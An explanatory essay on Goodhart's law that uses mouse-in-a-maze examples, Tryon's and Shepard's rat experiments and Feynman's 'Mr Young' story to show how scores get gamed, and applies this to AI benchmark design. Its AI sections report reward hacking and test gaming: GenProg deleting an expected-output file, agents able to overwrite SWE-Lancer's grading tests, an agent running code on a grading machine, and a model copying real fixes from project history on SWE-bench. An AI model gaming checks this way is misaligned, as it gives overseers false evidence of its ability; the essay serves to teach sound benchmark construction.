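# Gaming a measured score by shortcuts: Goodhart's law and the mouse in the maze

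## The mouse, the maze and the stopwatch

A researcher puts a mouse at the start of a maze and uses a stopwatch to time how long it takes to reach a piece of cheese. The researcher takes the time as a sign of how well the mouse finds its way, breeds from the faster mice and times their young. One day the fastest mouse turns out to be pushing through a loose panel in the wall and coming out beside the cheese.

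People call this gaming the measure. The tendency behind it is known as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. This happens wherever people reward a number, including in schools, police forces and central banks. It also happens in artificial intelligence (AI), where training repeatedly adjusts a system to raise a number.

The mouse with the panel is invented, but real rats have done similar things. Some have climbed out of a maze and run across the top to the food. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes others that seemed to find their way by slight differences in the colour of the walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The paper's only source is a personal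 communication from the early 1990s, which the researcher concerned, Nicholas Rawlins, confirmed by email in 2019, so the story is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

### The maze example

A simple example with fixed numbers makes the argument easier to follow. In this example, a population has three kinds of mouse, and mice of the same kind all take the same time on every run. Any run under 60 seconds counts as a pass.

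| Kind of mouse | How it reaches the cheese | Time | Starting share | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanderer | Tries passages until one leads to the cheese | 120 seconds | 90% | No |
| Navigator | Finds its way through the passages | 40 seconds | 9% | Yes |
| Panel-pusher | Goes through the loose panel | 12 seconds | 1% | Yes |

At the start, ten mice in every hundred pass, and nine of those ten found their way. A researcher who reads a pass as a sign of navigation is therefore right nine times out of ten, an accuracy that would be hard to match with many real tests. The researcher also can't detect the loose panel from the average time, which is 111.7 seconds and would be 112.8 if another wanderer replaced the panel-pusher. The panel does very little harm as long as the researcher only measures and does nothing with the results.

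The *intended skill* is the ability that the measurer (whoever sets the test and reads the result) wants to learn about or produce. Here it is the ability to find the way through mazes the mouse has not seen before, which takes more than getting through this one quickly. The *score* is the number the measurer records, in this case the seconds from start to cheese, with lower being better. The measurer can't observe navigational skill directly, so the time serves as a *proxy*, a score that stands in for something harder to observe. Most measures of ability are proxies, and this one works quite well at first.

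A *weak point* is a feature of the test or its scoring that lets a mouse score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. The loose panel is a weak point in the test. The scoring also has one, because the researcher stops the watch when the mouse reaches the cheese, whatever route it took. If the researcher voided any run through a wall, the loose panel would do no harm. A *shortcut* is a way of using a weak point to get a good score, in this case by pushing through the panel. A weak point can exist for years before any mouse uses it to take a shortcut.

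*Gaming* means getting a good score by a shortcut. It requires no intention to deceive, since the mouse that pushes the panel doesn't know it is being timed. Because of gaming, the researcher needs two percentages. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that meet the scoring rule, and the *solve rate* is the share that meet it without gaming. In the starting population, the pass rate is 10 per cent and the solve rate is 9 per cent, but the researcher can work out only the pass rate from the times alone.

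The researcher scores an *outcome*, the number of seconds the mouse takes to reach the cheese. The *process* is the sequence of steps that produced it: the turns, the dead ends and the push. A stopwatch at the finish doesn't record the process, but a camera over the maze would.

Finally, the *optimiser* is whatever changes the system to improve its score. Here it is selective breeding, but it could also be a trainer who rewards fast runs with food, or the mouse's own learning from one run to the next. With an AI system, it may be the training procedure or the system's own planning while it works on a task. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly and for how long the optimiser acts on the score. Even with the same maze, mice and stopwatch, changing the pressure changes which mice become parents. If every mouse that passes becomes a parent, nine parents in ten are navigators, but if only the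 fastest mouse in each hundred does, all the parents are panel-pushers.

### Where the law comes from

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985 and recounts the law's origin in *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). Research at the Bank, published in 1970, had found a fairly stable relationship in British data between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this finding to argue for dropping its direct limits on bank lending. If the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the quantity of money.

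The new system came in during 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Broad money, which includes interest-paying deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of system itself. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high rates that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. Such a loan adds to broad money without funding any spending.

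Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, behaved as before. Goodhart noticed that these relationships also broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. That observation became what Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes it as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's 1975 paper, which he reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), is about Britain's troubles with the 1971 system.

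This is only suggestive evidence for a general law. Critics at the time had a simpler explanation, that monetary policy was too loose. Goodhart agrees that policy was far too weak and that the boom was real, and adds that broad money surged before inflation did. So the indicator still carried some information, even after its old relationship with incomes and interest rates had disappeared. People keep trusting spoiled measures partly because they can still be informative.

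The version that most people now quote is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published it in 1997, adapting a line by Keith Hoskin. It appeared in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the "audit explosion" in British universities, the spread of procedures for evaluating performance. One of Strathern's examples was the upper second-class degree, which becomes less useful for telling students apart the more everybody expects them to get one.

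Campbell's law is named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes. Its earliest versions date from 1969, before Goodhart's footnote. According to the law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples is a schooling experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, where outside contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

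These statements differ in ways that matter to someone building a measure. Goodhart wrote about a relationship between quantities and said only that it will "tend to" collapse. Strathern's sentence is about a single measure and has no such qualification, which makes it more memorable but probably too strong. The second part of Campbell's statement is about damage to the activity itself. In the maze, the first two describe stopwatch times that are no longer much of a guide to how well the mice navigate. Campbell's describes the colony after many generations of hard selection, when the researcher has bred out the mice that navigate. None of the three explains how the failure happens, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure.

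### Reward hacking, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralisation

Writers on AI use several terms for failures of this family, and people often confuse three of them.

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, happens when an AI system achieves the score that its training or task rewards without fulfilling the score's purpose. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, was once given a test that compared a program's output with a stored file of correct output, and it passed by deleting the file.

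In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a cue that its designers did not intend it to use. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One model learned to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The scoring was sound in this case, since the model earned credit only for correct diagnoses. But pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital helped the model get many diagnoses right.

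*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system does well in training but has learned to pursue something other than what its designers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they then put the cheese in random places, the mouse ran to the corner and ignored the cheese. It could still navigate unfamiliar mazes well, and the reward was correctly specified as reaching the cheese. The central point of *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues (2022), is that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which distinguishes this failure from reward hacking.

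"Goal" here describes behaviour. In Langosco and colleagues' definition, a system trained on one reward, R, earns little of it in a new environment but still acts capably, as if it were maximising another reward, R′. The researchers infer R′ from where the mouse goes, and they allow that a different reward might fit the same runs.

During training, an observer would see the panel-pusher go through a wall, but would see the simulated mouse follow the passages to the cheese, as intended, and notice nothing wrong until the cheese moved. The pneumonia model is harder to place, because its diagnoses on familiar scans looked fine too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a mouse and cheese, distinguishes shortcut learning from goal misgeneralisation by what the system has learned. In shortcut learning it is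 a shortcut policy, an easy way of producing the right response, and in goal misgeneralisation it is a shortcut reward function, a simpler goal to pursue. The pneumonia model loses much of its apparent skill when the hospital token is removed, whereas the mouse still navigates just as well after the cheese is moved, but goes to an empty corner. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation may be the more dangerous of the two, because a capable system with the wrong goal can do harm that an incompetent one could not.

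Both "shortcut learning" and "gaming" describe the rats that smelled the paint, because they relied on an unintended cue and got a good score through a weak point in the test. The mouse at the loose panel is a clearer case of gaming. It gets its good time during selection itself, under the researcher's own rule, and every round of breeding from the fastest mice favours it over the navigators. The researcher sees falling times, which a successful breeding programme would also produce. Anyone who relies on such a score has to find out whether the optimiser will find the panel and whether anyone would notice if it did.

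## Stating what the score is meant to show

Whether a loose panel is a weak point depends on what the score is for, so the first step is to write down the claim that a good score should support. In the maze, at least three different claims could be described as the mouse being "good at the maze", and it is easy to collect evidence for one and then report another.

| Claim about the mouse | Evidence that would support it | Support from the panel-pusher's 12 seconds |
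|---|---|---|
| It reaches this cheese quickly | Fast times on enough runs to rule out luck | Full |
| It has learned this maze | Fewer wrong turns over repeated runs, with a check that it isn't just following the smell of the cheese | Very little, since it may know only one panel |
| It can find its way in new mazes | First runs in several mazes with different layouts | None |

In the starting population, the first claim is true of every mouse that passes. The figure of nine in ten for navigation is based on the assumption that the navigators could manage other mazes. A researcher working with real mice would have to check this, because a mouse that had memorised the turns of this maze might be just as fast.

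The claim also affects which number to record. A mouse can be quick because it knows the way or because it runs fast, and a time in seconds doesn't distinguish the two. Robert Tryon, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, counted wrong turns instead when he bred rats for their performance in a maze.

### Tryon's bright and dull rats

Tryon began in 1927 with 142 unselected rats. Each ran 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys and food at the end, and its score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley. According to Tryon's description, quoted in *The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951), he mated the best rats from the best litters with each other, and the worst from the worst litters, and repeated this in each generation. By the seventh generation the two strains, which became known as "maze-bright" and "maze-dull", hardly overlapped. Further selection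 made little difference. The psychologist W. T. Heron repeated the experiment with similar results.

A person who expects a rat to do well may handle it more gently or overlook some of its mistakes. To prevent this, Tryon used a mechanical device that delivered the rats into the maze without anyone touching them, and an electric recorder that logged each run. In 1963 Rosenthal and Fode gave students ordinary rats, told them at random that the animals were bright or dull, and found slightly better results for the supposedly bright ones. Some readers thought expectation might explain Tryon's strains too. *Tryon’s Rat Experiment*, an online overview, rejects that reading because the effect of expectation was small and barely reached statistical significance, and because Tryon's staff did not handle the rats during testing. This is a good defence of the scores, but it doesn't show what they measured.

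Error counts in this maze certainly measured something stable. *Individual Differences* (Tryon, 1942), a textbook chapter, gives their consistency among unselected rats as 0.99. On this scale, 1 means that the results of two comparable sets of trials agree perfectly on how the rats differ, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Rats that ran the maze again after six to eight months, more than a third of a normal lifespan, kept much the same ranking.

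Consistent scores can still measure the wrong thing. In an example from the same chapter, Yoshioka let rats choose between a long and a short path to food. When the paths were nearly equal in length, the rats as a group chose the short one only about half the time, which suggests that they couldn't tell the difference. Yet individual rats' scores were highly consistent. Each rat tended to keep turning to the same side, and the short path was always on the same side for any one rat, so some rats reliably scored well and others reliably scored badly. The consistency came from this turning habit, so it wasn't evidence that the scores measured a sense of distance.

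### What the bright rats were better at

Tryon tested how far maze performance carried over by running 141 unselected rats through a second maze, with 20 blind alleys. The correlation between errors in the two mazes was 0.77, so a rat that did well in one usually did well in the other. Other laboratories found lower correlations for other pairs of mazes, some not much above 0.5. The correlation between maze learning and other kinds of learning, such as working out how to get out of a box or choosing a lit path over a dark one, was about zero. Tryon concluded that "there is no such fact as general learning ability", at least in rats, only a number of separate abilities.

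In 1949 L. V. Searle tested the bright and dull strains on a wide range of tasks and found that they differed in motivation and fear, but found no good evidence that they differed in general learning ability. The bright rats were keener on food, less driven to escape from water, and timid in open spaces. The dull rats were afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus. Tryon had already noticed that the bright rats seemed more upset outside the maze and the dull rats more upset inside it. A hungry, calm rat could therefore make fewer errors in the maze than a frightened one that was equally able to learn.

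The "maze-dull" rats did better than the "maze-bright" ones on one task. In *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task*, Markowitz and Sorrells (1969) tested 25 descendants of Tryon's strains. To avoid an electric shock, a rat had to move to a lit compartment or, on other problems, a dark one. The rule reversed once the rat had chosen correctly ten times in a row. The "dull" rats needed an average of 93 trials to master each problem and made 37 errors, while the "bright" rats needed 119 trials and made 51 errors. The strains did equally well when the rule was to go left or right.

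Part of the explanation may be that the strains attended to different things. When rats in an earlier experiment were given an insoluble problem, the bright ones tended to stick to one side, while most of the dull ones followed the light. But Markowitz and Sorrells had also replaced food with shock, and they acknowledged that they couldn't yet separate the effect of the motive from that of the problem. They also cite studies from the early 1960s in which the bright rats lost their advantage when trials were spread over a long period, which is odd, because Tryon's rats had run only once a day.

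The bright rats may not even have known the maze as a place. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of experiments on how rats find shortcuts, notes that a rat could have solved Tryon's maze by memorising a series of left and right turns, or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats. Tryon had tried to rule out such explanations. With 76 trained rats, he turned off the lights, put a blanket over the maze, swapped its sections around and cut out part of the route. By the third altered run, the correlation between the rats' errors and their earlier errors was 0.95. Tryon took this as evidence that the rats had a general sense of direction and distance. Swapping the sections does count against a scent trail, but the remaining turns came in the same order, so a rat that had memorised them could still have done well.

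All this makes the advice in Tryon's chapter look sound. He recommends defining a trait as a specific measure in a specific situation. A researcher should write something like "total blind entrances in a given 10-unit T-maze during 30 trials" instead of "maze ability", which implies a capacity to learn all kinds of mazes, and should describe the conditions in full. A short name is acceptable as long as everyone remembers what it stands for. But elsewhere in the chapter, Tryon himself calls the error count a measure of "learning capacity" and describes his strains as bright and stupid learners.

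Markowitz and Sorrells similarly suggested in 1969 that researchers drop the labels "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" and describe the strains' differences by type of problem. *Inter-individual differences in laboratory rats as revealed by three behavioural tasks* reports that rats' behaviour in an open arena was unrelated to their behaviour on a raised, cross-shaped maze, although researchers still sometimes use the two tests interchangeably to study anxiety or exploration.

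The drawback of Tryon's advice is that almost everyone who runs such a test hopes to learn something broader than how often animals enter blind alleys in one particular maze. The practical answer is to state both exactly what was recorded and the broader claim, and then ask what evidence connects them. For Tryon's maze, the correlation of 0.77 is evidence that the score helps predict performance in similar mazes, while the zero correlations are evidence that it does not measure learning in general.

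### When a shortcut is the skill

In 1929 the American psychologist Karl Lashley mentioned in passing that a couple of his rats, after learning a maze of covered alleys, took a shortcut over the top. They pushed back the cover near the starting box, climbed out, ran straight to the goal box, climbed in and ate the food.

Edward Tolman, also at Berkeley, was impressed by this shortcut, though a researcher timing the rats might well have called it cheating. Many psychologists at the time held that a rat in a maze learns a chain of responses, each set off by what it senses at that point. Such a chain doesn't easily explain why Lashley's rats ran over the top, since nobody had rewarded them for doing so. Tolman thought that rats build up something like a map, and he distinguished two kinds. A *strip map* connects the rat's position to the food by a single path. A *comprehensive map* covers more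 of the surroundings, so the rat can still choose a sensible route if it starts from somewhere else or the usual way is closed. Rats with either kind may run the familiar maze equally well and differ only when something changes. Tolman also believed that too much repetition of one path, or too strong a motive, tends to produce narrow maps. If so, hard training on a single maze could make the skill less general.

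Lashley's rats are weak evidence for comprehensive maps. There were only a couple of rats, the report was incidental, and they might have smelled the food once they were on top of the maze. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reports that Tolman's later, more careful test, which blocked rats' usual path and offered new ones, has replicated poorly. Still, if Tolman was right about Lashley's rats, their run across the top was a better sign of spatial knowledge than another run through the alleys would have been.

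An unexpected route to a high score is sometimes exactly what the measurer hoped for, rather than a fault in the test. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores points for breaking them. When the AI company DeepMind trained a system to raise its score, the system learned to open a tunnel at one side of the wall and send the ball through, so that it bounced around behind the bricks and broke many of them. Most people who see this think the system has become good at Breakout. A measurer who disallowed every method the designers had not foreseen would rule out play like this.

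Breakout is a favourable case, though. The system can only move a paddle, so unless the program has a bug, it can do very little to score well while playing badly. Even here, the score doesn't perfectly match good play, because bricks further back are worth more points. That encourages a system to go for those first, when a human player might prefer to clear the wall sooner. A system that acts in the wider world has many more ways to get a good score, and its designers are less likely to welcome all of them.

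A score has been gamed if it no longer supports the written claim once the measurer knows exactly how the system got it. In Breakout, the claim is that the system plays the game well, and its use of the tunnel supports that. The maze score is meant to show that the mouse can find its way in new mazes, but pushing through a loose panel gives no reason to believe it can. If the researcher had only wanted mice that reach this cheese quickly, using the panel wouldn't be gaming.

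Whether Lashley's rats gamed the measure depends on what the researcher was trying to find out. Their run across the top is good evidence that they knew roughly where the food was, provided they weren't following its smell. It is weak evidence that they could find their way through the passages of a new maze, where they wouldn't know the food's location or have a cover to push back. If a researcher had recorded their times as evidence of that second ability, the rats would have been gaming the measure, however clever they were.

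The test works only if the measurer writes the claim before seeing the runs. A measurer who has already seen them may be tempted to change the claim, either to save an impressive score (for example, by deciding that the goal was resourceful mice all along) or to dismiss an unwelcome one. The measurer may also learn from a surprising run that the claim left out something important, such as a requirement that the mouse not damage the maze. The measurer should then rewrite the claim for the next test and state that the old scores were collected under a different one.

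### Skill without a good score

A poor score can also mislead, because an animal may have the skill and not use it. The classic evidence comes from experiments on *latent learning*, which is learning that doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

Hugh Blodgett published the first of these experiments in 1929. Three groups of rats ran a maze with six choice points once a day. The first group found food at the end every time. The second found none for the first six days and ate later in their home cages, and the third found none for the first two days. Without food in the maze, the rats kept entering blind alleys and seemed to learn very little. But their errors fell sharply within days of first finding food, so they had apparently been learning the layout all along. Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment with larger groups and a 14-unit maze, introduced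 food on the eleventh day, and saw the same sudden drop in errors.

Tolman thought the best demonstration came from Spence and Lippitt at the University of Iowa. Their maze was a Y with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. For seven days they ran rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty, making sure each rat went to both sides equally often. Then they made some rats hungry and others thirsty. On the next trial, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right. An observer could not have told from the rats' behavior in the first week that they knew where the food and water were.

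From Tolman and Honzik's data, Tryon calculated a correlation of 0.67 between rats' errors in 11 trials without food and their errors in the next 11 trials with it. The unrewarded scores therefore gave a fair idea of which rats would do better than others. But they badly underestimated how much all the rats had learned, so they would have been very misleading as evidence that the rats didn't know the maze.

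Motivation can differ between animals as well as between experiments. Tryon describes a study by Margaret Washburn, who compared how fast individual mice ran through a maze with how much they ate at the end. In some mice speed and amount eaten were closely correlated, by as much as 0.76, and in others they were unrelated. Washburn called the first kind "hunger-driven" and the second "activity-driven". Running time alone can't show whether a fast mouse wants the food or simply runs a lot, or whether a slow one is lost or knows the way but isn't hungry.

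So in the maze example, a time of 120 seconds doesn't establish that a mouse can't navigate. Before concluding that, the researcher could make sure the mouse is hungry, try a different reward, or see whether its errors drop suddenly when the reward improves. These checks matter more if the researcher uses the times to choose which mice breed. Keeping only the fastest would discard able but well-fed mice along with those that can't navigate. Over generations, the researcher would be breeding partly for appetite, as Searle's results suggest Tryon did.

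## Finding the weak points before the run

Once the claim is written down, the researcher can search the maze for ways to get a fast time without the skill. This is easiest before the first run, when no mouse has found the loose panel and no round of breeding has favoured mice that use it. A researcher who pushes on every wall panel by hand will probably find the loose one in a few minutes.

A researcher can look for weak points by following a run from start to finish as a cheat would. They list everything the mouse could sense, everything it could reach or move, exactly what counts towards the score, and every place the answer can be found. Each list tends to reveal a different kind of weak point.

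| Kind of weak point | Question to ask | Maze case | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue that leaks the answer | What else differs between the right choice and the wrong one? | The floor of one alley sounds different | A metal token in an X-ray gives away the hospital |
| Gap in the apparatus | What can the system reach or change that it shouldn't? | A loose panel, or a maze with no lid | The agent can overwrite the tests that grade it |
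| Fault in the scoring rule | What is the least that earns a pass? | The watch stops at the cheese, whatever the route | Doing nothing counts as success |
| Answer left within reach | Where is the answer, and can the system get to it? | The smell of the cheese leads to it | The correct solution is in a file the agent can open |

The researcher then tries each suspected route and checks its score. If the score is good, the researcher uses the written claim to decide whether the route matters. Some weak points fit more than one row, which is fine because the table is meant to make the researcher look in four places.

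The same questions apply to an AI *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. Some benchmarks test *agents*, AI systems that work through a task in steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The lists are longer for these benchmarks because an agent can reach and change far more than a system that only answers questions.

The pneumonia model that recognised hospitals relied on a leaked cue, the metal tokens in the scans. The tokens were not part of the intended test, and a doctor checking the scans for accuracy would have had little reason to think about them.

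*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a flaw in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs. The grading tests were in a password-protected archive that agents could reach. Even without the password, an agent could list the files and overwrite them, so it could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs. Agents sometimes find such flaws themselves. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), a paper on another agent benchmark, an agent working on an early version of one task managed to run its own code on the grading machine.

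CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, had a faulty scoring rule. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The benchmark gave credit if the pause command appeared in the database's log, whether or not the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

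In SWE-bench, agents fix real faults in published software, sometimes with the answers within reach. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4 per cent on it. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking through the project's stored history and copying the real fix.

### The floor cues at Michigan

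Leaked cues are often the hardest of the four to find, because the searcher may not be able to sense them. Psychologists at the University of Michigan spent decades on one such cue.

John Shepard, who led this work, built a maze that rats were supposed to learn only by *kinaesthesis*, the sense of their own movements. The maze was a row of identical units. In all but one, the same turn (left, for example) led to the next unit and the other led to a dead end. In the remaining unit, the rat had to turn the other way. *Principles of Animal Psychology* (Maier, 1964), a textbook first published in 1935, compares recognising that unit to recognising the last step of a familiar staircase in the dark.

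The rats learned these mazes with suspicious ease, even when there were as many as 29 units. In 1933 another psychologist, S. D. S. Spragg, ran four rats in an eight-unit maze and swapped the units around from time to time, so that nothing about a particular unit could help them. After 100 trials the rats still averaged about one error per run, usually because they made the final turn one unit early. They apparently couldn't tell seven units from eight by feel.

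Shepard tested his own rats by starting them from different units. A rat that relied on the feel of the whole route would have made the exceptional turn in the wrong place. The rats still made it in the right place, so they were recognizing the exceptional unit by something in it. Shepard changed one feature of the maze after another to find out what that was, and his student Quin Curtis describes the tests in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze* (Curtis, 1936).

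| Possible cue | What Shepard changed | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Raised the alley walls, moved the maze within the room, and ran the rats in darkness | Hesitated for a few trials in the dark, then ran as well as before |
| Walls | Straightened slight curves, bent the walls the other way, then shuffled all the panels | Ran as before |
| Smell | Wiped the alleys after each run, then turned the floor squares at the junctions so that any scent trail led into the dead end | Ran as before |
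| Slope of the floor | Jacked up the middle of the maze | Ran as before |
| Pieces of floor | Swapped the piece just before the exceptional junction with the matching piece one unit earlier | Became confused, and many made the exceptional turn one unit too early |

It was reasonable to suspect that Shepard's rats were using smell. In 1915 Stella Vincent had laid a trail of beef extract or cream cheese along the correct path of a maze, and her rats averaged 20.5 errors, compared with 66.6 for rats with no trail. This showed that rats could use a strong scent, but Shepard's tests suggest that his rats weren't relying on one.

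According to Maier, if animals do just as well in a maze after the experimenter removes a cue, the cue wasn't essential, although they might still use it if they had nothing else. If they can no longer learn the maze, it was essential. If they merely do worse, the experimenter can't conclude much, because removing the cue may have distracted them or made the task harder in some other way.

The rats that smelled the paint on the maze walls are a simple case, because they failed without the smell and so must have needed it. (A co-author of the paper about them has since said that this happened in Nicholas Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford.) Shepard's result was messier, since his rats became confused without failing completely, but the direction of their mistakes is informative. A rat that was only upset by the change might have gone wrong anywhere, whereas many of these rats made the exceptional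 turn where the exceptional piece of floor now was.

Shepard suspected that the cue was sound, because changes to the layers under the linoleum, which the rats never touched, disturbed them more than changes to the surface. He thought that their footsteps resonated differently in different parts of the floor. He tried to remove the differences with felt, cotton batting, thin strips of lead and pressed wood, among other materials, but the rats eventually found a usable cue in every one.

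### Curtis and the sand

For his 1931 master's thesis at Ohio Wesleyan University, Curtis spread sand 1.5 inches deep over a concrete floor, covered it with black oilcloth and built the unit maze on top. Rats that had mastered a five-unit maze in an average of 5.3 trials needed an average of 72.25 to master three units on the sand, according to Maier, and two of them had still not done so after more than 100. When Curtis started the trained rats from other units, they tended to make the exceptional turn at the third junction they reached, wherever it was. He concluded that they were going by feel and that the maze no longer gave them any other cue.

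Curtis re-examined that conclusion for a doctorate at Michigan. The rats might have ignored the floor because they could learn nothing from it, or because going by feel was easier. To find out which, he made feel unreliable by varying where the rat started. The exceptional unit stayed in one place, and the rat started two, three or four units away from it, equally often. Any fixed sequence of turns would now be right on at most a third of runs, so a rat that did better had to be getting some information from the maze.

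Seven rats trained on sand under a rubber sheet made 82 per cent of their runs without error, so there was a cue after all. When Curtis shifted the sheet by one unit, the rats followed it, making the exceptional turn one unit early in 33 of the next 42 runs. When he took the sheet away and trained them on bare sand, they still made 67 per cent of their runs without error. Stirring the sand disrupted their runs at first but later had no effect. Curtis thought they might be switching to cues from deeper down, or relying more on other things they could sense.

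Shepard made the sand deeper. Rats averaged 65 per cent on 3.5 inches of sand and 53 per cent on 9 inches. They did best on smooth concrete, at 87 per cent, and worst on suspended wire mesh, at 46 per cent. These figures don't give a clean ranking, because different groups of rats ran on different floors, those on the concrete had already worked on other mazes for Shepard, and the averages leave out three rats that did no better than a fixed habit would allow. The comparison between 3.5 and 9 inches of sand is firmer, because the same eight rats ran on both. All eight did worse on the 9 inches, even though they had more practice by then.

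Sand weakened the cue, but no floor removed it completely. Curtis also did not establish that the rats were relying on sound. Deep sand should deaden vibrations, so its effect fits Shepard's idea, but a stretched wire floor might be expected to vibrate a lot, and the rats found that floor the hardest. Curtis wrote that the results neither supported nor opposed the idea, and suggested testing it directly by making the whole floor vibrate continuously to see whether that masked the cue.

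### Feynman's "Mr Young"

Most people who have heard of this research know it from the physicist Richard Feynman. *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), a commencement speech at Caltech, is about research that looks like science but lacks its honesty about possible errors. As an example of good practice, Feynman described an experiment that "a man named Young" did in 1937.

In this version, Young had a long corridor with doors along both sides and wanted to train rats to go to the third door along from wherever he started them. But they went to the door where the food had been the time before. He painted the doors alike, used chemicals to change the smell and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the laboratory lights, and they could still tell which door it was. He finally discovered they were using the sound of the floor, so he put the corridor on sand. After that, the rats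 had to learn to go to the third door. Feynman complained that later experimenters carried on as before and never mentioned Young.

For years, nobody who looked for Young's paper could find it. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, recounts the search. The obvious candidate was Paul Thomas Young, a well-known animal psychologist, but none of his work that people checked involved sand floors. Then in 2023 a reader, Frederic Bush, searched for rats, sand and mazes without Young's name, and found Curtis's dissertation and the textbook that describes his earlier thesis.

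Gwern concludes that Mr Young was "probably" Curtis. The match is close: an experimenter rules out one cue after another, ends up suspecting the sound of the floor, uses sand, and gets rats that go by the third junction from the start. It would be surprising if someone else in America did all this at about the same time and left no trace. But the name is wrong, the year is slightly wrong, and Curtis used a row of maze units rather than a corridor of doors. No document connects Feynman with Curtis, either. Feynman could have read the textbook, heard the story at Cornell, where he taught after the war and where Curtis had briefly worked, or picked it up on a visit to Michigan in the late 1940s. The case for the Michigan research is therefore stronger than the case for Curtis himself, especially as Shepard carried out most of the early eliminations.

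Feynman's version is also tidier than the research. It presents the sound of the floor as a discovery, though it was a hypothesis. It ends with the sand solving the problem, which Curtis believed in 1931 but no longer believed in 1936.

The complaint that psychologists ignored Shepard's work is fair, though they had some excuse. He published a short notice in 1929 and almost nothing else about it for thirty years. When he submitted a full account, the journal's editor rejected it because the point about floor cues had been known for so long. Gwern knows of only one later experimenter, Robert Douglas in 1966, who explicitly tested for floor cues. Anyone building a test would benefit from reading about the weak points of earlier ones, but only if somebody has written them up.

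### Running an agent that lacks the skill

One of the easiest checks is to give the test to something that certainly doesn't have the skill it measures. A high score must then come from something other than that skill, so it reveals a weak point even if nobody suspected one.

Curtis worked out on paper how well a rat could score without skill. A rat that chose at random would make an errorless run one time in four from the nearest starting point, one in eight from the middle one and one in sixteen from the farthest, which averages 14.6 per cent. But rats soon fall into habits, and a rat that always made the exceptional turn at the third junction, say, would be right a third of the time. Curtis therefore used 33 per cent as the score to beat. The best unskilled strategy is generally a better baseline than a random one, because an optimiser will search for it.

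Zhu and colleagues did the same with an agent that does nothing. It passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with customers' requests. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, passed 35 per cent. The designers had deliberately made 38 per cent of the tasks impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. A good agent should look up the rules and refuse. For these tasks, the benchmark checked whether the booking records were unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing passed.

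The GPT-4o agent can read a ticket, and it may have passed many of the possible tasks while wrongly attempting some of the impossible ones. But a reader who saw only the two scores would rank it below an agent that can't read a ticket.

Different unskilled agents find different faults. Some τ-bench tasks gave credit if the reply contained certain text from the database, so an agent that replied with the entire database would pass them. An agent that does nothing would not have revealed this, and neither agent would have revealed that the tests in SWE-Lancer's archive could be overwritten without the password. It makes sense to try several: one that does nothing, one that always gives the same answer, one that lists every possible answer, and one that sees the task with the essential part removed. For the pneumonia model, that last check could have used scans with the lungs blacked out.

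The opposite check is to run something that certainly has the skill. If a known correct solution fails, the test is broken and will underrate capable systems. This happened in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Some of its tasks used live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

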